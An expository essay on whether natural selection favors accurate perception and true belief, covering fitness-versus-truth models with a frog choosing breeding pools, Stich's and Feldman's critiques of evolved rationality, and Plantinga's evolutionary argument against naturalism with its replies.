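# Does Natural Selection Favor Accurate Perception and True Belief?

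## What it means for perception and belief to track the truth

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread through a population because the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. It produced eyes, ears and brains, but philosophers, biologists and psychologists disagree about what this implies for the accuracy of perception and the truth of belief. One view is that selection has made both largely trustworthy, since an animal that badly misjudges its surroundings tends to die young. The rival view is that selection favors only useful behavior, which can come from percepts and beliefs that are false or bear little likeness to the world.

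Vision scientists mostly take the first view. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues reject it in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, but they begin by quoting scientists who hold it. David Marr, in *Vision* (1982), described the evolution of visual systems as a gradual movement toward representing "progressively more objective aspects of the visual world". Stephen Palmer wrote in *Vision Science* (1999) that vision "is useful precisely because it is so accurate". Geisler and Diehl (2003) were more guarded, writing that perceptual estimates nearer the truth have, "in general", greater utility than estimates farther from it. Much of the dispute is over how often this holds.

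The same reasoning extends to belief. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that our inborn sense of which things are alike is presumably a product of natural selection, so far as it gives us successful expectations (reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). In *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, Feldman (1988) describes a longer "tempting argument" that we use rational strategies because we have evolved. Its premises are that true beliefs help survival more than false ones do, that strategies that yield true beliefs therefore help survival too, and that such strategies are rational.

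Doubts that evolved minds track the truth go back to Darwin, who wrote of a "horrid doubt" about whether convictions that developed from the minds of lower animals deserve any trust. The philosopher Patricia Churchland held that a nervous system's main chore is to get the body parts where they should be for the organism to survive, and that truth comes last. Plantinga quotes both in *Evolution versus Naturalism* and argues that our ancestors' survival guarantees at most that they behaved adaptively. Selection acts on percepts and beliefs only through the behavior they cause. Whether it favors accurate ones therefore depends on how closely accuracy is tied to successful behavior, which the theory of evolution alone does not settle.

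### Fitness, percepts and payoffs

Fitness is an organism's expected success in leaving offspring. If it were the actual number of offspring, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, philosophers of biology widely prefer to treat fitness as a probabilistic disposition, something like fragility. A fit frog may be eaten before it breeds, just as a fragile glass may never break. *Redefining Fitness* (2025), a paper from the University of Chicago, also separates the probabilistic model of fitness from the actual outcome.

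The average number of offspring also does not fully determine how fast a type's population grows. A type that has two offspring every year and a type that alternates between one and three have the same yearly average, but over two years the first multiplies by four and the second by three. The models of perception mostly omit this effect and equate fitness with the payoff an organism collects over its choices.

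In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) imagine a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs fail to hatch if the water is too salty or not salty enough. A payoff function gives the fitness an organism gets from an action in each state of the world. One payoff function from their simulations fits this example well. If the salinity levels are numbered from 1 to 11, the payoffs for laying eggs are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0.

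A percept is the internal state that the frog's perceptual system produces in response to a pool. The encoding maps states of the world to percepts, which determines which pools the frog can tell apart. Suppose the frog can have only two percepts. One encoding might track how salty the water is, with one percept for salt levels 1 to 6 and the other for levels 7 to 11. Another might track how good the water is for eggs, with one percept for salt levels 4 to 8 and the other for all other levels, so that nearly fresh water and brine produce the same percept.

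"Veridical" means accurate about the world, but in the foraging models it has the narrower sense of preserving the order of the quantities perceived. The "how salty" encoding is coarse but veridical in this sense, because every pool that produces one percept is fresher than every pool that produces the other. The "how good" encoding is not veridical, because it groups pools by payoff regardless of their order in saltiness. Modelers call this an interface strategy.

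The "how good" frog does far better at choosing where to lay eggs. If all eleven salinity levels are equally common, its favorable percept goes with an average payoff of 17.6 and its unfavorable one with 4. The "how salty" frog's two percepts go with averages of 11 and 9.2, so choosing by them gains it very little. But this comparison depends on the frog having few percepts and only one task. A frog with eleven percepts, one for each level, could keep the order of salinity and still pick the best pool every time. Berke and colleagues then suppose that the frog also eats fly larvae, and that the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. A percept that groups the freshest pools with the saltiest is a poor guide to where the best larvae are.

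### Four things a mind can get right

Writers in this debate use "accuracy" in several senses. A mind can be right about individual facts, the order or structure of a quantity, the distinctions its tasks require, or the probabilities it acts on. Accuracy in one sense does not guarantee accuracy in the others.

Philosophers who write about belief are usually concerned with single facts. They call a belief-forming process reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs, an idea that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Epistemology* traces through Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge. For Plantinga, a faculty is reliable if "the great bulk" of its deliverances are true. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, point out that "reliability" covers two measures. World-to-head reliability is how rarely an organism errs given the facts, and head-to-world reliability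 is how often a belief is true once the organism holds it.

An animal's overall accuracy can differ a good deal from how often it is right when it judges that something is good. Suppose that one pool in ten is suitable for a frog's eggs, and that the frog accepts 90% of the good pools and rejects 90% of the bad ones. Out of 100 pools, it accepts 9 good ones and 9 bad ones. It classifies 90% of the pools correctly, but half of its beliefs that a pool is good are false.

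Perception can preserve the order of a quantity while getting every individual value wrong. A frog that sensed salinity as two levels higher than it really was would misjudge every pool but still know which of two pools was fresher. With the "how good" encoding, the frog can correctly judge that the water in each pool suits its eggs, yet be unable to rank the pools by salinity.

Perception can also track structure richer than order. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a paper on bees and bats, argues that an animal's internal model of the space around it has to follow the geometry of real space, so that straight lines in the world are nearly straight in the model. This claim is only about geometry, so a bat could have an accurate model of the space around it and still be wrong about what the objects in it are.

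The information a task needs is easy to confuse with the amount of information an organism has. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) separate the two with a small example. The world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task is to name the left-hand digit. One encoding groups 00 with 01 and 10 with 11. It retains one bit, meaning that it halves the possibilities, and it lets the agent answer correctly every time. Another encoding merges 00 with 10 and keeps the other two states separate. It retains more information, 1.5 bits on average, but the agent can only guess when the state is 00 or 10, so it can be right at most 75% of the time.

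It would be wrong to conclude that ignorance pays. As Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also show, adding distinctions to those an encoding already makes never lowers the best attainable score, so long as the extra distinctions cost nothing. The one-bit encoding wins because it keeps the right distinction. (Some modelers call it ecological veridicality when an organism keeps exactly the distinctions that its whole range of tasks requires.)

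Drawing a useful distinction can benefit an organism even when it leads to more false beliefs. Roche and Sober compare two frogs that live among flies and small inedible pellets. The cautious frog only ever believes "fly or pellet" or "neither". It is never wrong, but it swallows every pellet it meets. The bolder frog tries to tell flies from pellets and sometimes fails. Despite its errors, the bolder frog does better on average if pellets are more common than flies, if swallowing a pellet does more harm than eating a fly does good, and if the frog has at least some skill at telling them apart.

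### Bayes' rule and expected payoff

That leaves probabilities. An organism rarely has a percept that only one state of the world could have caused. A flat image on the retina, for instance, is compatible with many three-dimensional scenes. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate state once the percept has occurred:

P(state | percept) = P(percept | state) × P(state) / P(percept)

The prior, P(state), is how common the state is. The likelihood, P(percept | state), is how often that state produces the percept. Multiplying the two and dividing by how often the percept occurs gives the proportion of those occurrences in which the state is present. Vision scientists use Bayes' rule to model how the visual system interprets a scene. For example, the system appears to give a high prior to light from overhead, and so to favor one interpretation of ambiguous shading.

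Prakash and colleagues work through a case with three foods, and their numbers also work for three kinds of pool. In this version, the frog cannot sense salinity directly. It can only tell taste A from taste B, and each kind of pool sometimes has one taste and sometimes the other.

| Kind of pool | Number in every 28 | With taste A | With taste B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
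| Too fresh | 12 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Too salty | 12 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Nine of the thirteen pools with taste A are too fresh, so the probability that a pool with taste A is too fresh is 9/13, or about 69%. Nine of the fifteen pools with taste B are too salty, which gives a probability of 9/15, or 60%.

The expected payoff of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. The expected payoff is (1 × 20 + 9 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 13 = 5 for taste A and (3 × 20 + 3 × 4 + 9 × 3) / 15 = 6.6 for taste B.

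Suppose two frogs each choose between a pool with taste A and a pool with taste B. The first frog assumes each pool is the kind that its taste makes most likely. It therefore assigns a payoff of 4 to taste A and 3 to taste B, chooses A, and averages 5. The second frog compares the expected payoffs without guessing which kind of pool each one is. It chooses B and averages 6.6.

The first frog makes the best available guesses but still loses, because the likeliest state is not the one that matters most to the choice. This result depends on a rare and very large reward. If the ideal pool were worth 6 instead of 20, both frogs would choose taste A. Truth still matters to the winner in one sense, since its advantage depends on the correct probabilities. But it need not represent those probabilities, because selection could have simply given it a liking for taste B.

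### Why selection may stop short of the best design

A calculation of this kind identifies the best of the strategies being compared. Real populations may never reach it, and one reason is that perception takes resources and time. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) describes a trade-off between the harm of ignorance and the demands of perception, since an organism that tracks more needs more memory and processing. Simple models often leave out those demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* presents one in which an organism can respond to a cue or ignore it. Whether responding is the better strategy depends on how reliable the cue is, how common each state of the environment is, and how much the responses differ in fitness, but the calculation leaves out the resources needed to detect the cue. Perception also takes time. Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution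 and truth* gives the example of an animal that is still making sure it has seen a leopard when the leopard leaps.

Selection also works only on the variants that a population contains. Roche and Sober repeat a joke by the biologists Krebs and Davies that zebras would benefit from machine guns to repel lions but don't have them. If no frog has ever had a mutation for a third percept, selection cannot produce frogs with more than two.

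The frequency of a trait can also change by chance, which biologists call drift. Drift is strongest in small populations. As Prakash and colleagues note, a single mutant with no advantage eventually takes over a population of N individuals with probability 1/N. In a pond of 50 frogs, that probability is 1 in 50. A slight advantage raises it only slightly, so a small gain in accuracy will usually vanish before it can spread.

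Environments also change, but selection fits an encoding to the pools where past frogs bred. If the best salinity for the eggs shifts, a frog with the "how good" percept will keep preferring water that suited its ancestors, whereas a frog with a fine-grained sense of salinity would only have to change its preference.

Because of these limits, a model in which an inaccurate encoding wins does not show that any animal has that encoding. An error observed in an animal also does not show that selection favored the error for its own sake, since it may have arisen by chance, been left over from earlier conditions, or resulted from saving resources.

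### The kinds of evidence

Philosophers ask whether true belief would be likely if selection acted only on behavior, and whether someone who accepted that account of their own mind could still trust it. Their arguments cannot establish how often accuracy and success coincide in practice. Mathematical models and simulations can show which encoding or belief-forming rule wins under stated payoffs and costs. The result depends on those assumptions, and, as Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues stress, relating the payoff in a task to reproductive success requires a separate model.

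Observations and experiments on animals and people show which errors organisms make and how large those errors are, but seldom show the history of selection behind them. Experiments on neural networks bear on the more general question of whether a system trained only for performance comes to contain information about the structure of the world. Researchers can examine a network's internal workings far more completely than a brain's, though training differs in many ways from selection over generations.

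## Stich's argument that evolution does not make people rational

Philosophers who infer good reasoning from evolution usually argue that bad reasoners die out. Quine wrote that creatures whose inductions are always wrong "have a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die out before reproducing their kind". Nanay quotes this remark alongside Jerry Fodor's claim that Darwinian selection guarantees that organisms "either know the elements of logic or become posthumous".

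The philosopher Stephen Stich attacked this line of thought in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) and again in a book, *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). Psychologists had been reporting that people make systematic errors in simple reasoning problems, and some philosophers had replied that no experiment could show people to be irrational. Stich found hints of an evolutionary version of that reply in the work of Daniel Dennett and filled in the missing steps. The result is the "tempting argument" that Feldman describes, to which Stich's book adds a first premise about design:

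1. Natural selection produces designs that are close to the best possible for fitness.
2. The best way of reasoning for fitness is a reliable one, because true beliefs generally help an organism to cope better than false beliefs do.
3. A reliable way of reasoning is a rational one.
4. People are the product of a long process of natural selection, so they reason rationally, and experiments that seem to show otherwise are flawed or misread.

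Stich rejects all three premises.

### Designs, rats and toads

Stich answers the claim about near-optimal design by pointing out that a single gene often has several effects. A gene that gives an arctic animal a useful white coat may also damage its eyes. A white animal with good eyesight would be fitter still, but selection cannot produce one if no available gene has only the good effect. The same could be true of genes that affect reasoning.

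Stich replies at greater length to the claim that selection favors reliable reasoning, starting with experiments on rats by the psychologist John Garcia. In one design (Garcia 1981), thirsty rats licked a spout, and each lick brought either a sweet taste or a clicking light. The experimenters then punished the drinking with a shock to the feet or with X-rays that made the rats ill. Shocked rats learned to avoid only the "bright, noisy" water, while rats that had been ill learned to avoid only the sweet water. Stich adds that one illness is enough to produce a strong aversion, even when the radiation comes up to 12 hours after the meal. Rats do not learn to avoid the cage they ate in or pellets of a particular size. If they ate two foods before falling ill, they are more likely to avoid the unfamiliar one than the most recent one.

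A rat that behaves like this acts as if it believed that the food made it ill. In the laboratory that belief is false, because radiation caused the illness. Stich suspects that it is mostly false in the wild too, where many illnesses come from viruses and bacteria that food does not carry. He knew of no study of what makes wild rats ill, but he says that his argument does not depend on one. No biologist would be puzzled if most of these beliefs were false, since a rat loses little by avoiding harmless food but can die from eating poisonous food.

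The rat's judgments about food, like the frog's judgments about pools, can be mostly right even if most of its rejections are mistaken. Suppose the rat tries 100 new foods. Three are poisonous and make it ill, seven are harmless but are followed by an illness with another cause, and the other 90 are harmless and are not followed by illness. The rat rejects the ten foods that were followed by illness, seven of them wrongly, so it is right about 93 of the 100. A rat that never blamed its food would be right about 97, but it would eat all three poisons again. Stich is therefore right that a more accurate rule can be more dangerous.

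Stich uses a toad to argue that reliable reasoning is not the same as rational reasoning. According to the biologist John Alcock, a certain species of toad needs only one bad experience to learn not to eat a noxious millipede. The same toad will swallow BBs, the metal pellets used in air guns, as they are rolled past it until it is too full to jump. Its rule for judging food is usually right, but Stich doubts that this makes it a good rule to apply to BBs. He concedes that it is hard to say what would be rational for a toad, and turns to a human example. The Azande of Central Africa treated ringworm with fowl excrement, which looks like the infection, and epilepsy with the burnt skull of a red bush-monkey, whose jerky movements look like a seizure. Expecting causes to resemble their effects may have served early humans well enough, but it is a poor way to find medicines.

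This objection goes against the common assumption, described by Rysiew (2008) in *Rationality Disputes*, that rational processes of belief formation are in some way the proper means of reaching truth. A defender of that view can reply that a process is rational wherever it is reliable. That would save the premise, but the evolutionary argument would then show only that people reason well about problems like those our ancestors faced. It could not show that a psychologist who finds errors on an unfamiliar problem has misread the results.

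### The card task and the Republican lawyer

The best-known experiment Stich relied on is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. In one version, subjects see four envelopes that show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. They are asked which envelopes they must turn over to test the rule that if an envelope has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The correct answer is the vowel and the odd number, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose the vowel and the even number, or the vowel alone.

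In a version with partly masked cards and a rule about circles, five of 128 university students (about 4%) answered correctly. When the experimenters uncovered a card that broke the rule, many subjects agreed that the rule was false but still insisted that they had not needed to see that card. By contrast, 22 of 24 subjects chose correctly when the task used real-looking envelopes and the rule "if it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it" (5d meant five old pence).

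Stich's example of faulty probability judgment comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They gave subjects personality profiles and asked how likely each person was to be, for example, a lawyer, a Republican, or a Republican lawyer. Every Republican lawyer is a lawyer, so nobody can be more likely to be a Republican lawyer than to be a lawyer. But when a profile sounded like a Republican and unlike a lawyer, subjects rated "Republican lawyer" as clearly more likely than "lawyer". Stich does not report how often subjects answered correctly. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how closely the profile resembles each stereotype and then average the two.

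Both results have held up, but researchers now read the card task differently. Stich attributed people's success with stamps to a more "realistic" rule, though in a footnote he cited a forthcoming paper in which Griggs and Cox called the effect "elusive". According to *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), it is well established that people do better with concrete content, especially when the rule concerns an obligation or a permission. The stamp rule states an obligation, so the original comparison changed both the familiarity of the material and the kind of rule. Evolutionary psychologists have taken such results as a sign that selection built specialized mechanisms for recurring problems. Stich later discussed their challenge to the "bleak" reading of the experiments in *Rethinking Rationality*, written with Samuels and Tremoulet.

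Other researchers question whether the usual answer to the card task is an error. In *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, Chater and Oaksford try to explain thinking as an adaptation to people's goals and surroundings, and they say that this approach radically reinterprets results usually taken as evidence of irrationality. Someone who suspects that a certain mushroom makes people ill, for instance, would sensibly ask the few people who are ill what they ate. A healthy person who ate the mushroom would refute a strict rule that it always causes illness, but there may be thousands of healthy people to ask. Choosing the even number in the card task is like asking the ill people, which is often a good policy even though it is a mistake when there are only four cards and the rule is strict.

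Gerd Gigerenzer and others have challenged the probability error too, arguing that people reason badly about the probability of a single event but do much better when asked about frequencies. Rewording the question this way helps in some experiments, but in others the error persists. Tversky and Kahneman also found the error among practicing physicians, who judged that a patient with a blood clot in the lung was more likely to have both breathlessness and partial paralysis than to have partial paralysis.

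### Cohen on competence

L. Jonathan Cohen, a British philosopher, argued in 1981 that such experiments could never show a fault in people's underlying ability to reason. His argument, which does not depend on evolution, starts from the question of how anyone establishes what good reasoning is. Cohen answered that we collect people's intuitions about particular inferences and look for the simplest set of principles that fits most of them. A psychologist describing people's reasoning competence would use the same intuitions in the same way and arrive at the same principles, so the theory of how people should reason must match the theory of their competence. People still make mistakes, but these come from causes such as inattention and limited memory, much as a fluent speaker sometimes produces an ungrammatical sentence.

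Stich uses Cohen's comparison with language against him. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, and whether people also differ in reasoning competence is an empirical question. If they do, Cohen's method produces several theories of good reasoning and no way to choose between them. Stich rejects the idea that each person's competence is right for that person, because a stupid inference does not become a good one by matching the rules in someone's head. He also rejects majority rule, because most people ignore regression to the mean (the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one) and he thinks they are wrong to do so. He prefers a standard he had proposed with the psychologist Richard Nisbett, which defines good reasoning by the principles that experts accept after reflection.

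Results from the card task give some support to both sides. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) cites a study in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the abstract version. Professional mathematicians presumably have the necessary logic, so choosing the wrong cards is weak evidence that someone lacks competence. But some of Wason's subjects stood by their answer with the counterexample in front of them, which does not look like a lapse of attention. In *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* (1991), Stich conceded to Cohen that subjects may misunderstand a question or bring in extra premises, and that any particular finding of bad reasoning might be wrong, but he could not see why every such finding had to be wrong.

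### Feldman's criticism of both sides

Feldman also rejects the evolutionary argument for rationality, but he thinks that some of Stich's criticisms of it fail because they rely on unsubstantiated interpretations of results from experimental psychology. Attributing false beliefs to the rats takes considerable interpretation, because Garcia observed only that they avoided a taste. To have a false belief, the rat must believe that the food is poisonous. If it believes only that the food may be dangerous, its belief could be true nearly every time, and if it merely dislikes the taste, it has no belief that could be false. The rat would behave the same way in all three cases. Stich replied to the point about dislikes that selection could just as well produce cautious false beliefs. That may be so, but then the rats only illustrate how this could happen and are not an actual case of it.

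Feldman's own two objections to the evolutionary argument do not depend on what rats believe. First, even if rational strategies are advantageous, it does not follow that we use them, because whether they evolved also depends on drift and on a suitable mutation arising. Second, natural selection need not favor reliable strategies for forming beliefs exclusively, or even primarily. Feldman and Stich therefore largely agree that the argument fails, but disagree about whether the experiments help to show it.

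Their shared conclusion is that evolution does not guarantee rationality, which is much weaker than the claim that people are irrational. Even if selection could have produced poor reasoners, it could also have produced good ones, and only studies of how people reason can settle which it did. Explaining away all the experiments Stich cites would still not show that evolution makes people rational. One can also defend a weaker claim than Quine's or Fodor's. Nanay, for example, holds that selection favors reliable mechanisms for producing the representations that guide action.

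### Why prefer truth?

Stich also asks in *The Fragmentation of Reason* why anyone should want reliable reasoning. In a 1991 summary of the book's argument, he imagines a genie who offers to change how our minds work so that we have more true beliefs and fewer false ones. He thinks most people, once they see what truth is, will not find the offer especially tempting.

Stich's reason is that truth depends on a mapping from brain states to states of affairs. A belief is true if the state of affairs it maps to is real. The ordinary mapping links the belief "Thales drank water" to an ancient sage and to H2O. Another mapping could link the same brain state to the sage and to "H2O or XYZ", where XYZ is some other substance. Under that mapping, the belief is what Stich calls TRUE* if Thales drank either substance. Countless such mappings are possible, and Stich sees nothing special about ours except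 that we inherited it.

Some of the alternatives would even serve us better. In an example from the book, Harry is due to take a flight that leaves at 7:45 and will crash. He will die if he believes the true departure time, but if he believes that the flight leaves at 8:45, he will miss it and live. Under a mapping that swaps these two beliefs and leaves all others alone, Harry's false belief counts as "true", so beliefs that are "true" in this new sense serve him slightly better than beliefs that are true in the ordinary sense.

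Solomon (1994), in a review of *The Fragmentation of Reason*, objects that having several acceptable notions of truth is no reason to stop caring about truth, particularly when those notions differ only over occasional sentences. Wrenn (2010), in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable*, agrees that Stich's argument fails, because true belief can be useful even if something else is more useful, just as a moped is useful for getting to work even if there are better ways to get there.

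Wrenn then uses Stich's idea for an argument of his own. Suppose that one brand of hammer is sturdy and blue and another is fragile and yellow. Blue hammers drive nails better, but not because they are blue. Wrenn thinks that truth is like the color. Acting on a true belief can fail, as when someone rightly believes that aspirin will cure a headache but a prankster has filled the bottle with sugar pills. Acting on a false belief can succeed by luck. Call a belief "helpful" if acting on it would achieve its goal. Then

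P(success | helpful and true) = P(success | helpful) = 1

Once we know a belief is helpful, learning that it is also true does not change the probability of success. Wrenn concludes that truth does not cause the success, and so has no value as a means to it.

This argument seems to prove too much. We could call a hammer "effective" if it would drive the nail when swung. Given that a hammer is effective, learning that it is sturdy does not change the probability of success either, but sturdiness is Wrenn's own example of a property that does matter. The difficulty is that "helpful" has success built into its definition. Wrenn answers a related complaint, that his property is artificial, by saying that ordinary truth rests on an equally untidy mapping, but this does not remove the difficulty. He also accepts that most useful beliefs may be true. If they are, selection for useful beliefs will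 tend to produce true ones, whatever explains their usefulness.

It is less clear that selection could produce beliefs with one of Stich's more useful substitutes for truth. Harry's false belief saves him only because that particular plane crashes, and no inherited way of forming beliefs could anticipate that. The philosopher William Lycan made a similar point about "gruth", his example of a truth-like property that would be more adaptive than truth. He argued that people's lives vary too much and too unpredictably for selection to have built a mind that aims at gruth, and that selection could hardly do much better than to give us methods that lead to truth. In his 1991 reply, Stich grants Lycan's point about gruth. He still suspects that our minds are much less likely to produce true beliefs than Lycan thinks, but he calls this "a brutely empirical question" and admits that neither of them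 has much evidence.

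## Plantinga's argument against combining evolution with naturalism

Stich doubted that evolution makes people good reasoners. Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher, goes further and argues that anyone who thinks unguided evolution produced the human mind has a reason to distrust every belief they hold. He first published the argument in 1991 and developed it in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). He revised it in 2002, when he replied to a volume of critics, and again in 2011. Plantinga accepts that evolution may have happened much as biologists describe, but he objects to combining it with naturalism, which he defines as the belief that there is no such person as God or anything like God.

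Let N stand for naturalism, E for the claim that our minds evolved as current theory describes, and R for the claim that our cognitive faculties are reliable. Plantinga then argues in four steps:

1. P(R | N&E), the probability of R if N and E are both true, is low or "inscrutable", meaning that we cannot tell what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts N&E and sees this has a defeater for R.
3. Anyone with a defeater for R has a defeater for every belief their faculties produce, including N&E.
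4. No argument can remove this defeater, because following any argument means relying on the same faculties. N&E is therefore self-defeating.

A defeater is a reason to give up a belief. Suppose you know that a woman is a lifeguard and conclude that she swims well. If you then learn that she is Frisian and that 45% of Frisian lifeguards swim poorly, you have a defeater for your belief. If you also learn that she graduated from a lifeguarding school that gives degrees only to excellent swimmers, that defeats the defeater. Plantinga thinks that nothing could defeat the naturalist's defeater. Even if he is right, naturalism could still be true, but nobody who had followed the argument could rationally believe it.

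Step 1 is about what selection is likely to produce, and the other steps are about what it is rational to believe. A critic can defeat the argument by refuting either kind of claim.

### Paul and the tiger

To support step 1, Plantinga imagines creatures like us that evolved without guidance on another planet. Their beliefs might have no effect on their behavior. Or beliefs might affect behavior only through their physical properties, such as which neurons fire, and not through their content, or what they are about, a view called semantic epiphenomenalism. In both cases selection could not favor true content, so Plantinga rates reliability as improbable or inscrutable. A third possibility is that content affects behavior but does harm, which he thinks unlikely enough to ignore. The last is the common-sense view that content affects behavior and usually helps.

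Even then, Plantinga says, false beliefs could lead to behavior that helps an animal survive, because actions come from beliefs and desires together. Paul, a prehistoric hominid, meets a hungry tiger and runs away. He might think that the tiger is a friendly cat and that the best way to pet it is to run from it. He might want to be eaten but think that this tiger is unlikely to eat him, so he leaves to find another. Or he might take the tiger for the starting signal of a race he wants to win.

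Plantinga then puts rough numbers on these possibilities, though he calls the idea of a real calculation "laughable". He gives a probability of 0.3 to content affecting behavior and 0.7 to its having no effect, and puts the probability of reliable faculties at 0.9 in the first case and 0.2 in the second:

P(R | N&E) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41

He notes that someone who thinks the two cases equally likely would instead get a probability of 0.55 that our faculties are reliable. The conclusion that this probability is low therefore depends heavily on the claim that the content of beliefs probably has no effect on behavior.

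### A thousand beliefs

A materialist can reject that claim by holding that having a certain content is the same thing as having certain neural properties. Since neural properties cause behavior, content does too. In the 2011 version, Plantinga grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that the same neural properties would cause the same movements whether the content was true or false. He concludes that each belief has about a 0.5 chance of being true. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, and its faculties count as reliable only if at least 750 of those beliefs are true, the probability that its faculties are reliable is less than 10⁻⁵⁸, the same as the probability of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin.

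The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption of independence is hard to defend. Beliefs come from shared faculties and from one another, so an eye that misjudges one distance will probably misjudge the next. If all 1,000 beliefs were true or false together, the extreme case, the probability of reliability would be 0.5. That is much higher than the probability under independence, but still not high enough to answer Plantinga's argument.

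The assumption that each belief has a 0.5 chance of being true matters more. If the chance were 0.7 and the beliefs were independent, the probability that at least 750 of 1,000 were true would be below one in a thousand. If the chance were 0.8, that probability would be above 99.9%.

*Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction?* (Marques Segundo, 2023) argues that Plantinga begs the question by setting the probability that a belief is true at 0.5. If a predator is nearby half the time, and a worm believes "predator" 95% of the time when one is nearby and 5% of the time when none is, then 95% of its predator beliefs will be true. For only half of them to be true, the worm would have to be just as likely to form the belief when no predator is nearby. Its beliefs would then be useless as a guide to predators, which is what Plantinga set out to prove.

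Plantinga's reason for the figure is that truth makes no difference to what a belief causes. But Fitelson and Sober (1998) had already found a gap in this reasoning in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*. A low barometer reading is evidence of rain, even though it may add nothing once we know that a storm is approaching. In the same way, once we know that a belief produces useful behavior, its truth may add nothing to our estimate of whether selection will keep it, and yet true beliefs may be more likely to produce useful behavior. Suppose that half of 100 beliefs are true, and that 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones lead to useful behavior. If selection keeps only the useful beliefs, whether or not they are true, it keeps 40 true ones and 10 false ones.

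Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, use a mushroom to make a similar point, that the truth of a belief can affect the result of an action without affecting the movement itself. A hominid who believes the mushroom is safe will eat it whether or not the belief is true, but will be poisoned if the belief is false.

Plantinga rejects the suggestion that a belief helped our ancestors because it was true. He argues that the belief's neural properties explain the behavior, and that they would be present whether or not the belief was true. His example is dreams, where any usefulness of having a belief does not depend on its truth. That seems right about dreams, but people rarely act on a dream while dreaming, whereas they do act on beliefs about which mushrooms to eat, and such a belief is useful only if eating the mushroom turns out well.

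### Alligators and witches

Other critics doubt that false beliefs could guide behavior for long. In *In Defense of Sensible Naturalism*, Draper (2007) imagines finding an alligator in his bathtub. A false belief that the tub contains a dangerous mermaid would also keep him out of it. But most of the false beliefs he might have, such as that the tub is empty or that the alligator is gentle, would get him killed. Paul's lucky errors show that survival does not guarantee true beliefs. Plantinga also claims that survival is not even evidence of true beliefs, but Draper replies that it is strong evidence.

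Law, in *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, describes a hominid that always expects the opposite of what it has observed. Having seen that others live if they eat, it concludes that eating will kill it. If it wants to die, it will eat and survive. But it has also seen that hominids who forage get food, so it concludes that the way to get food is not to forage, and it starves. Law argues that no fixed set of desires could make such a method of reasoning safe, because a desire that compensates for one mistaken conclusion makes another fatal.

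Plantinga needs errors that are systematic and harmless, and he offers examples. In one, Paul thinks that all plants and animals are witches. His belief "that witch is dangerous" is false, since there are no witches, but it still gets him away from the tiger. Lemos (2003), in *A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology*, quotes a 2002 version in which a tribe believes that God created everything and thinks only in phrases like "the tiger creature approaching me". If there is no God, nothing fits those descriptions and all the tribe's beliefs are false, but its members behave as sensibly as anyone else.

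Draper answers that someone who believes "this witch is an alligator" also believes, at least implicitly, "this is an alligator" and "this is dangerous", both of which are true. Lemos doubts that early humans had an idea as sophisticated as "creature of God", and thinks their beliefs were more like "that's food". Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think that witch-believers were ever among the variants selection could act on.

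The tribe example shows that a creature could thrive with mostly false beliefs, if we count beliefs one by one. But the tribe's members can still tell tigers from trees and ripe fruit from unripe. Because these distinctions are accurate, the example gives little support to the idea that evolved creatures might be badly wrong about their surroundings.

Reliability is also not all or nothing, so Fitelson and Sober recommend estimating it separately for each subject, and Boudry and Vlerick object to the choice between R and not-R. Plantinga partly agrees. He says that even if useful behavior made reliable faculties likely, this would not extend to philosophy or advanced mathematics, because almost nobody needs Gödel's theorems to survive.

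Marques Segundo also objects that Plantinga does not compare competing types of creature. Selection needs variation, so the question is whether creatures with 50% reliable faculties would outcompete those with 90% reliable faculties, given the disadvantages of each. Imagining a successful creature with false beliefs does not answer this question. Marques Segundo accepts that naturalists who think reliable faculties would win must make the same comparison.

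### Law on content and behavior

Law (2012) argues in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief* that selection would favor true beliefs even if their content had no effect on behavior. Take a thirsty man with a brain state that, together with a strong desire for water, makes him walk five miles south. That state is far more likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south than the belief that there is water five miles north, or that Paris is the capital of Bolivia. If the water is to the south, he survives and his belief is probably true, whereas a man whose brain state sends him north probably has a false belief and dies. As long as a belief's content depends partly on the behavior it causes, selection for the right behavior will tend to favor true beliefs.

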